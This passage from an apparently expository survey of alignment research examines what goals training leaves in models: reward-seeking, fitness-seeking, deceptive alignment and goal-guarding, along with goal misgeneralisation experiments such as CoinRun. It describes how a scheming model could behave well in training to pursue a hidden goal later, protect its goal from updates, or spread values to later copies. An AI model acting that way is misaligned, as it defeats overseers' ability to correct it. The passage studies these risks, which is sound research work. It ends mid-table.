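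*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studied this difference experimentally. *Auto-induced distributional shift* is a change in the data caused by the algorithm's behaviour. It can be desirable, as when a collision alarm makes drivers brake and so prevents the crash it predicted. An incentive to cause such a shift is *present* if causing it would improve performance. The incentive is *hidden* if the learner would not come to respond to it above chance levels even with ample capacity and training, and *revealed* if the learner would.

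Krueger and colleagues built two small environments in which the intended behaviour was to ignore the incentive. In one, a model predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is 0. But predicting more than 0.5 for one of them removes the randomness from the other at the next step. This adds a little over 0.25 to the average squared error now and makes the next step easier to predict.

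The other environment is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting earns the agent 0.5 more on the current step than cooperating, whatever it did on the previous step. But an agent that always defects earns −0.5 per step, compared with 0 for one that always cooperates. The experimenters set the algorithm to count only immediate reward, so the agent was supposed to defect.

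With ordinary training, learners almost always behaved as intended in both environments. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called *population-based training*, which trains many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, including their weights, and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. The loss and rewards did not change, but with large populations and short intervals the learners often exploited the shift. This can happen because defecting scores higher when the inner algorithm compares two moves from the same position, but the outer loop compares whole learners, each in a position created by its own past moves, and there a habitual cooperator outscores a habitual defector.

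Population-based training produced cooperation even when it compared learners after every step, so the outer loop does not work only by looking further ahead. Krueger and colleagues suggest that it picks up a correlation, since an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated last time too, and cooperators therefore tend to be in the better position. To test this, they ran *Q-learning*, which estimates the value of each move from past rewards, with no outer loop and no weight on future reward. In 10 of 30 runs that differed only in their random choices, it learned to cooperate most of the time instead of defecting as intended. This required a particular starting memory and starting position, without which it always learned to defect. Setting an algorithm to ignore the future therefore does not reliably hide an incentive to change the future.

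### The simulated recommender and the proposed remedy

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. Whenever the recommender showed a type of user an article in the top position, that type became more interested in the article's topic. Users' loyalty to the site also changed depending on how much the top article interested them. The recommender was a small neural network trained with SGD to predict clicks. The researchers compared groups of 20 recommenders with and without population-based training, in 20 trials with matched random seeds.

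The outer loop raised accuracy faster, but it also made users' interests change faster and further, and the mix of users change faster. A more accurate recommender might cause more change anyway, but when the two kinds of training were compared at equal accuracy, recommenders with the outer loop still changed users more above 60% accuracy. At low accuracy they changed them less. Recommendations change users by design in the simulation, so it isn't evidence of how strongly they do so on real sites. It does show that the choice of training procedure can increase the change while the written loss stays the same. This doesn't establish that a recommender had learned a goal of changing users, because the outer loop could have kept networks whose predictions happened to have that effect.

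A company could also select for models that steer their users without a formal outer loop. Suppose it trains several versions of a product by ordinary supervised learning, gives each to a different group of users for months, and keeps the version with the best metrics. If the versions change their users in ways that affect those metrics, the company is selecting partly for steering, even though no single training run rewards it.

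Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called *context swapping*, which rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment. When a learner makes its environment easier, it is then moved to another copy and a rival gets the benefit. In the two small environments, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of ordinary training, although with ten learners and comparisons after every step the agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Context swapping also prevented the failures of Q-learning. In the simulated recommender, it made no significant difference to how much users changed, and without the outer loop it mainly made learning worse. Krueger and colleagues think this is because the copies diverge as their users change, so a recommender suited to one set of users is moved to another with different interests.

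## Arguments about which goals training leaves in a model

When every training maze has a red door, neither the reward nor the regulariser distinguishes a model that seeks doors from one that seeks red things, so something else must determine which one training produces. The main proposals for what that is come from reasoning about how training works, not from measurement, and many of the disagreements between them are about what SGD favours.

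### The behavioural selection model

The *behavioural selection model* of Alex Mallen, an AI safety researcher, starts from the principle that an AI model will tend to have motivations that produce behaviour which causes training to keep those motivations. It describes the AI in terms of *cognitive patterns*, which are computations inside the AI that affect its actions. A pattern's influence is roughly how much the AI's choices would change without it, and training selects a pattern by increasing its influence. A *motivation* is a pattern that favours whatever actions it predicts will lead to some outcome, such as gaining long-term power or closing every bracket in a piece of code. Like a "learned goal", a motivation in this sense is a way to predict behaviour and implies nothing about the mechanism.

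To compare motivations, Mallen draws a causal graph of what a model's actions lead to. For a model that learns to write code by reinforcement learning, the main path is

$$\text{actions}\to\text{tests passed}\to\text{reward}\to\text{influence in deployment}\to\text{long-term outcomes}.$$

Reward gives a motivation more influence over the model because the update strengthens the computations that produced the rewarded actions. Motivations that aim at any point on this causal path can do equally well in training. Passing tests leads to selection, so a model that aims to pass them gets selected. Making as many paperclips as possible over the coming decades is a consequence of selection, because the model can only work on it if the motivation survives training, so a capable model with that aim would also try to earn reward.

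A model can also be motivated to pursue something that correlates with being selected, such as a copy of the reward that the system writes to a log file. Training favours this motivation too, as long as the model can raise the logged number only by passing tests. The advantage disappears if the model can edit the file directly, because doing so doesn't raise the reward used for training. Whether training favours this motivation therefore depends on what the model can do, even when the reward function stays the same.

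Mallen describes three families of motivation that can all reach the maximum reward. *Fitness-seekers* aim at selection itself or at a close cause of it, such as reward. *Schemers* aim at a consequence of selection and seek reward as a means to it. The third family consists of mixtures of narrower motivations that together happen to produce the rewarded behaviour in every training environment. The three families would lead to different behaviour outside training, for example if developers credibly offered a model high reward for something useless or harmful, and the model knew that they would train the tendency away afterwards.

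| Motivation | Response to the offer | Likely behaviour in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeker | Accepts | Acts as if somebody may be grading it |
| Influence-seeker | Declines, to avoid removal | Behaves well while developers can still remove it |
| Schemer | Usually declines | Seeks power when that looks safe |
| Mixture | Depends which motivations apply | Similar to training on familiar tasks, hard to predict on others |

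Such offers are hard to interpret in practice because a model may reason at length about what the testers want it to believe, as *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* reports.

A model that pursues the goal developers intended may not earn the maximum reward. If some of the tests contain mistakes, a model that writes correct code will fail them, while one that copies the expected answers will pass. Mallen argues that this makes the intended goal less likely but does not rule it out, because real training stops well short of the maximum. This agrees with the theorem of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, in which a wrong goal stays in place if it loses little enough reward, although in Mallen's case the small loss protects the intended goal.

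### Fitness-seekers outside training

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from an AI safety organisation in which Mallen develops this family further, argues that reward is only one of several things a fitness-seeker could want. In reinforcement learning, the update for an action at time $t$ depends on its *return*,

$$G_t=r_t+\gamma r_{t+1}+\gamma^2r_{t+2}+\dots,$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at time $t$ and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. Language models usually receive a single reward at the end of an episode. Without discounting, every action then has the same return, so a model that wants reward for the episode behaves just like one that wants return for its current action.

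A third possibility is that the model wants influence in deployment, by whatever means. Details of the training algorithm can favour this goal. Many algorithms limit how much one update can change an action's probability, often to about 20%. Suppose each point of above-average return raises the probability by 10%, up to that limit. A choice that always earns 2 points above average then becomes 20% more likely. A gamble with a one-in-ten chance of earning 30 points above average, and otherwise none, has a higher expected return of 3 points, but its probability rises by only 2% on average because a win is capped at 20%. A model seeking return would take the gamble, while one seeking influence would take the safe option because it gains more influence that way.

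Redwood Research distinguishes two kinds of reward-seeking model, which could behave differently once rewards stop. One always acts as if it is in training, and the other cares about reward in proportion to its estimated chance of being in training. Suppose a model of the second kind cares 100 times as much about reward as about gaining power when it is certain that it is in training. When it becomes 99.9% sure that it isn't, reward counts for 0.1 and power still counts for 1, so its behaviour could change completely without any change to its weights. Training favours the first kind, because the second pursues reward less when it wrongly thinks it has been deployed. But this pressure is weak if nothing in training makes the model as confident that it has been deployed as real deployment does.

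Testing adds another stage of selection. If developers keep retraining a model until it stops accepting the offers in the table, they remove obvious reward-seekers. The model that passes may have the intended goal, but it could also be an influence-seeker or a schemer.

### Reward as a shaper of habits

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that reinforcement learning should not be expected to produce a model that mainly wants reward. The argument begins with the update rule. In the simplest policy-gradient methods it is

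$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta\sum_tG_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t),$$

where $\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$ is the probability of the chosen action in the current situation. Reward enters only as a number that sets the size and direction of each change. If the maze agent stepped forward because it recognised a door, the update strengthens that recognition and its link to stepping forward. The agent need not have any concept of reward for this to work. On Turner's view, reward shapes habits of thought that apply in particular contexts, and those habits may later grow into values.

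Turner's strongest argument is that selecting for reward selects equally for everything that always accompanies reward. In the red-door mazes, training favours seeking doors or red things as much as wanting reward. Evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, yet it produced people who want many other things. An agent may even have a reason to avoid becoming a reward-seeker. If it already cares about putting rubbish in bins and knows that pressing its reward button would train it to press buttons instead, pressing the button would work against that goal.

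Critics answer that when training rewards something other than doing the task, a model that works out what will be rewarded scores higher than one that simply does the task, so gradient descent tends to favour it. Turner replies that an agent learns only from actions it tries. For example, an agent that likes raspberries, which earn a reward of 1, could foresee that eating a blueberry worth 100 would change its tastes, and so avoid blueberries. But an agent able to foresee that could also foresee the reward. It would avoid the blueberry only if it already cared more about raspberries than about reward, and whether training produces such an agent is the point in dispute.

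Turner has since withdrawn one step of the argument, the 2022 expectation that an agent would acquire other values long before it learned what reward was. Language models have already read about reward when their reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen reasoning about reward from the start. Turner still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't by itself produce a model that reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. A model that copies expected answers into its code is not a counterexample, because it might care only about passing tests, not about reward or anything else that follows from passing them. A mixture of narrow motivations explains its behaviour at least as well as reward-seeking does.

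### What happens when motivations tie?

If several motivations earn the same reward, the outcome can depend on how common each one was at the start. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, from an alignment research group, treats a model as a weighted mixture of cognitive patterns. Let pattern $i$ have share $\pi_i$, proportional to $e^{\theta_i}$, and average reward $r_i$, and let $\bar r$ be the average over the whole mixture. Following the gradient changes each $\theta_i$ at the rate

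$$\pi_i\,(r_i-\bar r).$$

Two patterns with the same reward have the same value in the brackets, so the more common one grows faster and the gap between them widens.

For example, suppose a pattern that always fails starts with 90% of the mixture, an aligned pattern with 6% and a misaligned one with 4%, and that the last two always succeed in training. When the success rate reaches 99%, the aligned pattern has 91.5% and the misaligned one 7.5%. Swapping the two starting shares swaps the final shares but leaves the training curve unchanged. The swap affects behaviour only on inputs where the aligned and misaligned patterns act differently.

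If the patterns earn equal rewards and start with equal shares, full-gradient training keeps the shares equal, but small batches make them unequal by chance, and the imbalance then grows. This is one way a random seed could determine which goal a model learns. If the rewards differ, the pattern with the higher reward always comes to dominate in this model, though a bad start can delay this for a long time. Geodesic present these results as intuitions about what might happen in language models and do not claim to have shown that it does.

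*Physics of RL* (2026) analyses when reasoning about reward would come to dominate during training if it starts out rare. Suppose the model reasons about how the grader will score it in a fraction $p$ of its attempts at a task. If these reward-seeking attempts earn $s$ on average and the rest earn $l$, expected reward is $ps+(1-p)l$. Reward-seeking attempts may earn more at first, but the others also improve with practice, and $l$ can catch up with $s$.

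A stripped-down version of this model shows why the variety of tasks might matter. Suppose there are $N$ similar environments, and each update to the habit of reasoning about reward carries over to every other environment at a fraction $c$ of its strength. While $p$ is small, training from an initial value $p_0$ gives

$$\frac1{p_0}-\frac1{p(t)}\approx\big(1+c(N-1)\big)\int_0^t(s-l)\,dt'.$$

Reward-seeking grows rapidly if the right-hand side gets close to $1/p_0$ before $l$ catches up. If the integral can reach 10 and $c$ is 0.1, a habit that initially appears in 1% of attempts needs about 91 environments, and one that appears in 0.1% needs about 991. A starting frequency ten times lower therefore requires about ten times as many environments. The simulations in *Physics of RL* also give an approximately straight line when the starting frequency and the required number of environments are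 plotted on logarithmic scales.

This conclusion depends heavily on what transfers between environments. In the simplified version, if ordinary skills transferred as well as reward-seeking did, $l$ would catch up faster by the same factor, and adding environments would make no difference. Arithmetic, for example, also transfers widely, and it has nothing to do with wanting reward. *Physics of RL* lists several of its own assumptions as unrealistic, including that getting better at the task without thinking about reward does not help on attempts where the model does think about it. It proposes experiments to measure these quantities. Until someone measures them, the scaling law is a hypothesis about variety in training and can't be used to predict how much variety is too much.

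### Could almost any long-term goal survive training?

In *Does SGD Produce Deceptive Alignment?*, Mark Xu makes a strong case that it could. A student at an etiquette school, for example, might care only about eating sweets, which the school forbids. If the student also cares about eating sweets after graduation, the best plan is to behave perfectly and graduate quickly. A model that is *deceptively aligned* follows the same strategy, behaving well in training so that it can pursue its own goal later. To do this, the model needs a goal that extends beyond the current training episode, enough understanding of training to see why behaving well would help, and a belief that the goal will survive.

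Xu combines a counting argument with a claim about the path of SGD. The counting argument is that few goals are identical to the training objective, and few would reliably direct a model to find out what the objective is and follow it. But a huge variety of long-term goals give a model a reason to perform well in training, so a random model that performs well will probably have one of those. The claim about the path is that when a rough proxy agrees with the objective in 99% of cases, only the other 1% correct it, so progress on the goal slows while the model's knowledge of the world keeps improving. If the model comes to understand training before its goal is right, it starts to act as if it had the right goal, and the pressure on its actual goal disappears. Showing it the cases where its proxy fails would restore the pressure on an honest model, but a deceptive model would also learn to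 handle those cases.

AI Optimists' *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, rejects the counting argument by applying it to ordinary learning. A network that learns to add four-digit numbers faces 100 million possible pairs. If it trains on 992 of them, there are

$$19{,}999^{\,99{,}999{,}008}$$

ways to assign the possible sums to the remaining pairs, nearly all of them useless. Yet trained networks do generalise to new sums. Nor is this because networks can't represent the bad solutions. Researchers have deliberately trained image classifiers to be nearly perfect on their training data and no better than chance on new data, and the weights of these classifiers are often close to those that ordinary SGD finds.

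The free coefficient $c$ in the cubic example is a similar case, since it could take infinitely many values but gradient descent from zero always reaches the same one. To estimate how likely training is to produce a certain kind of goal, we have to multiply the number of such goals by the chance that training reaches each one. A million scheming goals with a chance of one in a billion each add up to 0.1%, while a single other goal with a chance of 1% would be ten times as likely. Without a theory of those chances, we can't infer much from the number of possible goals.

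Defenders of the counting argument can accept this and still give scheming substantial probability, because they don't know which goals SGD favours. If you know only that a town has a thousand Chinese restaurants and one Indian one, it seems reasonable to guess that a stranger ate Chinese food. The success of ordinary generalisation doesn't fully refute their argument either. A schemer would also do well on new sums, because the tests come from the same source as the training data and the schemer's strategy is to play along. The addition example therefore shows that SGD is strongly biased towards some solutions, but not whether that bias makes schemers less likely.

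AI Optimists suggest that training is biased against producing schemers, because networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change, and a schemer has to behave very differently in response to a subtle cue. They also doubt that a model would contain a separate goal that training could swap for another. Suppose a hospital has a language model propose plans for operations and a classifier pick the one least likely to lead to a lawsuit. With enough proposals, the system might choose a plan to keep cleaning the operating theatre and never operate. It would be exploiting the classifier's mistakes without having any broader plan to prevent lawsuits. This is a good reason not to infer that a system has a coherent long-term goal just because it searches for high-scoring plans, though a system trained end to end on long tasks might plan in a more unified way.

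Xu's claim about the path of SGD does not depend on the count and is harder to dismiss. Modern language models learn about training before reinforcement learning begins, as the argument requires. But they also learn what people tend to want and what an assistant is supposed to do. If training can build on those concepts, it may reach the intended goal without the long series of small corrections that Xu describes.

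### Does unused reasoning wither?

A schemer has to reason that it wants reward only as a means to some further goal, and that it should stop seeking reward if a better route to that goal appears. Redwood Research suggests that, because no better route appears in training, this extra reasoning may fade, leaving a fitness-seeker that wants reward for its own sake.

Ordinary gradients don't clearly remove a computation that the model doesn't use. If the computation has no effect on the model's actions in training, the gradient of the loss with respect to it is zero, so SGD doesn't change it. Something else, such as weight decay, stochastic collapse or updates that reuse the same weights for another purpose, has to remove it. Weight decay has little effect in a short run. With a learning rate of one in a million, a decay coefficient of 0.1 and 10,000 updates, an unused weight shrinks by 0.1%.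 With the same decay coefficient and a learning rate of 0.0003 over 100,000 updates, which is closer to pretraining, it shrinks by 95%.

A schemer decides to play along by reasoning about its long-term goal, so each reward strengthens that reasoning along with the action. Training would work against the reasoning only if it reduced reward. A penalty on long answers would favour a model that skips those steps, and a schemer would lose reward if it mistook a training episode for a real opportunity to pursue its goal. Geodesic similarly suggest that if a scheming motivation sometimes leads to defection, an honest one produces the rewarded action slightly more reliably and could overtake it from a much smaller starting share. The strength of these pressures depends on how often schemers make mistakes, which is unknown.

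### Can a goal guard itself?

The motive for scheming depends on the goal surviving. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines this assumption in the report *Scheming AIs* (2023). The extreme version is that a model's goal *crystallises*, or stops changing, once the model starts seeking reward for strategic reasons. On this view, the goal already directs the model's abilities at reward, so changing it would not increase reward, and SGD will improve only the abilities.

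Carlsmith doubts that goals and abilities separate so neatly. Suppose an altruist agrees to stack bricks in a desert for a million years in return for a fortune to give away, while a machine adjusts the altruist's brain to make good stacking more likely. Trying hard at the task might not protect the altruist's values, because learning to stack very well could involve learning to love neat bricks and hate crooked ones. Similarly, an animal rights activist who works at a factory farm to raise money might become hardened to the suffering there, yet still donate at the end.

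Another problem is that the goal might drift. If wanting paperclips and wanting staples both lead a model to seek reward, training neither protects one goal nor pushes the model towards the other. The gradient then leaves the content of the goal where it started, as it does the coefficient $c$. Drift requires noise, regularisation or shared weights, so a zero gradient alone implies neither crystallisation nor free drift. A model that expected to end up wanting staples would also have less reason to seek reward for the sake of paperclips. A model that wanted staples would face the same problem, so it isn't clear that the strategy could work for either goal.

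A looser version of goal-guarding requires only that the surviving goal be close enough to the original. A model that wants paperclips might accept being changed to want blue paperclips, since it would still get most of what it wanted. It might also cooperate with training because refusing would change its goal even more. This version seems more plausible than crystallisation, but it works only if the change is small. If the model ends up caring only about bricks, its plan has failed, and developers no longer face the schemer they started with.

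A model could also try to make its performance depend on its goal, for instance by checking whether it still aims to make paperclips and deliberately failing if it doesn't. SGD would then preserve the goal, unless it removed the check. Because gradients measure the effect of tiny changes, the check would have to respond to tiny changes in the goal, not just to its complete replacement. Carlsmith thinks this would be very hard for any model that isn't vastly superhuman.

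### Reflection

One objection to the behavioural selection model is that it leaves out reflection. A capable AI system might think about its own motivations, notice conflicts and revise them, and the revised motivations may differ from those that training selected. Mallen accepts the objection and says that reflection might turn out to be the dominant cause of AI motivations, but argues that the behavioural selection model is still useful for predicting systems in the short and medium term. Mallen adds that culture as well as natural selection shaped human motivations, and expects AI motivations to evolve in a similar way during deployment.

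Redwood Research argue that fitness-seeking is especially likely to change under reflection. A model that wants to maximise its current reward, for example, has little reason to pass that goal on, so even a small long-term motivation might gradually replace it. It also isn't obvious what seeking more reward would involve in new situations, such as if an agent gained full control of its own reward process. Both arguments suggest instability, but neither predicts which goal would replace the old one. This makes it harder to infer a model's lasting goals from its training, even if the selection argument correctly predicts its goals at release.

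### When selection continues in deployment

A model that learns continually has no single moment of deployment for which to predict its motivations. The causal graph still applies if "influence in deployment" is replaced with "influence at time $t$", but the causes then include everything the system has done and learned up to that time. The forum post *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* proposes three ways values could change.

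Continual learning could change a model's goals most directly through the work the model does after deployment. Developers can choose their own training tasks and remove those that reward bad conduct, but users choose tasks for other reasons. People whose employers reward billable hours can become less honest about their time, and people who work in sales may get better at manipulating others. An agent that learns from similar rewards could change in the same direction. Jobs that last weeks may also reward planning towards distant outcomes. Developers can currently make safety training one of the last influences on a model before release, but with continual learning, the model's work would influence it after that training.

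What shifting objectives leave in a model also depends on how they vary, according to *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds*. If the objectives share enough structure, one general disposition may serve them all. If they conflict but the model can tell them apart, it may learn a separate policy for each and a switch between them. If it can't tell them apart, it may keep replacing one strategy with another. For an agent that spends alternate months seeking doors and seeking keys, the switch is the outcome most likely to mislead a tester, because the door-seeking policy could seem to have vanished during a key month and then return intact when its cue reappears.

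Values could also change through *value systematisation*, Richard Ngo's term for when an agent comes to see its earlier values as special cases of something simpler and broader. A person might start with many ordinary moral intuitions and come to care mainly about total welfare. An assistant trained to be helpful, harmless and honest will meet cases where these conflict, and may settle them by ranking one above the others. New beliefs can also change values. The philosopher Derek Parfit concluded that no sharp boundary separates one's future self from other people, and therefore that it makes little sense to care greatly about one and not at all about the other. A continual learner can store such a conclusion and act on it in later sessions. The change might be an improvement, but developers can't assume it will be.

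The remaining route is *memetic spread*, in which values pass between copies of a model through shared memory or shared weight updates. Mallen argues that values which favour long-term influence have an advantage because they give a copy a reason to write things that will influence later copies. Suppose 1% of copies hold such a value, and each round of shared learning multiplies the odds that a copy holds it by 1.1. After 50 rounds, 54% of copies hold it. If developers also run corrective training that multiplies the odds by 0.9 each round, the combined factor is 0.99 and the value slowly dies out, so the balance between the two rates matters more than how many copies started with the value.

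The routes can reinforce one another. An agent might pick up a bad habit from its job, turn it into a general principle by reflecting on it, and then store the principle where other copies will read it. If the memory is ordinary text, developers can inspect and delete it, which is much harder with a change to the weights. But text is also easier to copy, so an agent could reproduce its acquired personality elsewhere without access to its weights. Continual learning could also help developers correct a mistake soon after it appeared instead of waiting for the next version, although a method that is good at adding skills during use won't necessarily be good at correcting values.

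## Experiments on small models

The arguments about motivations all depend on which goals SGD favours. With small models, researchers can investigate this by training hundreds of agents with the same reward but different training data or random seeds. They then test the agents in situations where the candidate goals would lead to different behaviour, and count how many behave in each way.

### CoinRun

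*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2022) reported the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation. Its best-known example uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is worth 10 points and is the only way to score. In every training level the coin was at the far right, next to a wall. The rest of the level varied, so the agent had to learn to run and jump instead of memorising a sequence of moves. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

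An agent that ignores coins still collects many, because they are often in its way. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up named after the game, trained a standard agent on 100,000 levels and found that it got the coin in 59% of 50,000 test levels. To account for accidental collection, Langosco and colleagues estimated how often an agent would hit an invisible coin. Their agent missed the coin less often than this baseline implies, so the coin seems to have influenced it somewhat.

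They also gave a formal definition of goal misgeneralisation, which has to separate an agent with the wrong goal from one that is merely incompetent. It compares two explanations of a *trajectory* $\tau$, the sequence of situations and actions in one episode:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R),\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d).$$

The first is the probability of the trajectory if the policy is an *agent* pursuing some reward function $R$, averaged over a prior $\eta(R)$. The second is its probability if the policy is a *device*, a fixed rule $d$ that chooses actions without pursuing a goal. A policy misgeneralises its goal if it earns low reward in the test environment and, on average, its trajectories there are more probable if it is an agent than if it is a device.

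Langosco and colleagues compared the agent and device explanations of a policy's behaviour in a small grid. When a policy walked to the goal's old position, its trajectory was about eight million times as probable under the agent explanation as under the device explanation. When a policy had memorised one route and moved randomly if started elsewhere, they calculated a 93% chance that it was a device. They note that a useful prior over goals is hard to choose in a complex environment, and that the sums quickly become intractable. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) adds that Langosco and colleagues never formally defined low reward. Without a definition, it is unclear whether an agent that gets the coin 59% of the time has low reward.

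The CoinRun agent might have learned to head for a wall rather than to move right, since the coin was always beside one. To test this, the experimenters made the end wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and went through every time. However, the training algorithm also trains a *critic*, which estimates future reward and guides the updates to the part that acts. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. The two parts had therefore learned different proxies from the same rewards.

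### How much variety is enough?

Langosco and colleagues next trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure, and larger fractions reduced it further. Judging by the follow-up's figure, an agent that ignores the coin would miss it in about 41% of the levels with random placement. If 2% of levels have random placement, the agent would lose only about 0.8% of the available reward. Under the theorem of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, training could leave an error of that size in place, but here it mostly removed the error.

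The coin's position didn't have to be fully randomised either. Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level could find coins anywhere. But in a maze version, Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to reach cheese in the top-right corner, then widened the region where the cheese could appear, and the mouse kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

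Variety in the training levels affects which goal the agent learns when it separates the candidate goals. The original levels differed in terrain and enemies, which taught the agent to play well but did not reward pursuing the coin over reaching the end of the level. Moving a few coins changed the support of the training distribution, so that pursuing the coin earned more reward than heading for the end.

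### Colour or shape?

In another maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 tests, apparently generalising by colour rather than shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents to find out why.

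Ramanauskas and Şimşek first noticed that the original test wasn't a fair choice, because the agent receives a shrunken picture of the maze in which lines were invisible about half the time but gems only a fifth of the time. They redrew the objects in pure colours, used only 5×5 mazes, and removed dead ends so that an agent could always reach either object without crossing the other. Training an agent took 40 minutes of processor time instead of 40 hours, and the first agent they trained still preferred the yellow gem.

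They then trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed and tested each in 1,000 mazes. They measured skill by episode length, which averages 4 steps for a trained agent and 96 for a random one. A competent agent steps on an unwanted object by accident in about 20% of mazes, so they counted choosing an object 80% of the time as a full preference.

Most of the 100 agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, but several equally skilled agents had no preference. When the line was green, many agents preferred it, while others still preferred the gem. When the line was blue, some agents lost much of their skill.

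The way the agent receives colour explains this behaviour. The network receives each picture as three channels, which are grids of numbers for red, green and blue. Yellow is high in red and green and low in blue, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through the red channel, the green channel or both, and get the same training reward. An agent that relies on the green channel can't easily detect a red line, so it goes to the yellow gem. If the line is green, the agent can detect both objects, and it often chooses the line.

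Patterned backgrounds complicated this because they were not equally bright in the three colour channels. Against black backgrounds, about as many agents preferred red lines to green ones as preferred green to red, and many had no strong preference. The strength of an agent's preference for green lines over red ones accounted for 56% of the variation in how strongly it preferred the yellow gem to the red line ($R^2 = 0.56$).

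"Prefers colour" and "prefers shape" were therefore poor descriptions of most of these agents. A tester who had seen only the choice between the red line and the yellow gem would have predicted the wrong choice for many agents once the line was green. The channel explanation predicts more, but it leaves 44% of the variation unexplained. Reliance on the green channel also can't explain why one agent preferred green lines to red lines and red lines to yellow gems. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that this agent had learned the shape and also had a weaker preference for green.

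To look for rarer cases, they trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which is visible in all three channels, and tested them on 11 pairs of objects. Only one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line and remained highly capable. If one run in 512 produces such an agent, a developer who trains five agents has a 1% chance of producing one and would need about 1,500 runs for a 95% chance. The true rate is uncertain, though, because taking 22 measurements of each of 512 agents is likely to turn up something unusual.

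### A second stage of training

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether agents keep a learned goal after training on a different one. They trained 12 agents, each to reach one type of object, such as a red cross. They then trained eight copies of each agent, each with a different second goal, which gave 96 two-stage agents. For every pair of objects, they placed each agent in 100 mazes and recorded which object it reached first.

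No training maze in this part of the study contained two objects, so the reward did not require consistent preferences between them, but the agents were fairly consistent anyway. Brown and Young used three quarters of the pairs to give each object a single score for each agent. The agents preferred the object with the higher score in 90% of the remaining pairs. Shape affected their choices more than colour, contrary to the original result with the yellow gem, so which feature matters more seems to depend on the objects and the network.

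After the second stage, agents still valued features of their first goal, even when the second goal had none of those features. If the two goals shared a feature, its value rose further, and the new feature gained less value than it would have otherwise.

Brown and Young's model of this process treats an object's value as the sum of the values of its features. Each training stage changes the values of the current goal's features until their sum reaches a fixed level. In a simplified version, all features are equally easy to learn, every value starts at 0 and the fixed level is 1. Training on a red cross then gives red and cross a value of 0.5 each. A second stage on a black ring gives black and ring 0.5 each, so the two goals end up equally valuable.

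If the second goal is a red ring instead, its value starts at 0.5 because it is red. Training adds 0.25 to red and 0.25 to ring, which brings the red ring to 1. The red cross is now worth $0.75+0.5=1.25$, so the agent would prefer its old goal to the one it was just trained on. The full model also allows for some features being easier to learn than others and for the network confusing them. It predicted the choices of 298 agents better than a version that used only the last stage. A version that left out the order of the stages did almost as well as the full model, so order explains little of the variation.

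This is direct evidence that a learned goal can outlast further training, but the persistence was passive. The second stage contained no red crosses, so the agent never lost reward by going to one. The agents also had no concept of training, so the results have no bearing on whether a model could deliberately protect its goal. Brown and Young trained one agent for each sequence of goals, so individual preferences could partly reflect the random seed. Averaging over many sequences reduces this problem.

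### Two grammar rules

In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) applied the same design to small language models. One of their tasks is to turn a statement into a question by moving an auxiliary verb to the front. For "the dog does chase the cats that can swim", the right answer starts with "does". A model could get this right with a *linear* rule, which moves the first auxiliary, or with a *hierarchical* rule, which moves the auxiliary of the main clause. The rules give different results for "the dog that can swim does bark", where only the hierarchical rule gives the correct question, "does the dog that can swim bark?"

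All the training questions were of the first kind, so a model using either rule scores 100% on them. On the second kind, a model using the linear rule scores 0% and one using the hierarchical rule scores 100%. A tester therefore can't tell from the training questions which rule a model has learned. This is the same problem as with the coin, although a grammar rule isn't a goal.

The models were also trained to copy statements word for word. Qin and colleagues varied only these copied sentences and found that they determined how the models generalised on the questions. The important feature was *centre embedding*, in which a clause comes between a subject and its verb, as "that can swim" does in the second example. None of the 50 seeds learned the hierarchical rule when the copied sentences had no centre embedding, but the models strongly favoured that rule when all the copied sentences had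 it. Qin and colleagues explain that a model can link subjects to verbs in simple sentences by looking at nearby words, but centre embedding makes it more efficient to track the sentence's structure.

They then mixed the two kinds of copied sentence in different proportions and again trained 50 seeds on each mixture. Every run reached perfect accuracy on ordinary test questions. On the questions that separate the rules, every run that stabilised ended at either 0% or 100%, so an average over seeds of, say, 60% would not describe any of these runs. The proportions changed the odds of each outcome, and with some mixtures both were common.

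In other runs, accuracy on the separating questions never stabilised, rising and falling while ordinary accuracy stayed perfect. The rule the final model follows in those runs therefore depends on when the developer stops training. More training, even on unchanged data, could replace that rule, and a standard validation set would not detect the change.

The *diversity* of the copied sentences, measured by the number of different sentence structures among them, mattered separately. With centre-embedded sentences, Qin and colleagues found three regimes:

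| Different structures | Typical result |
|---|---|
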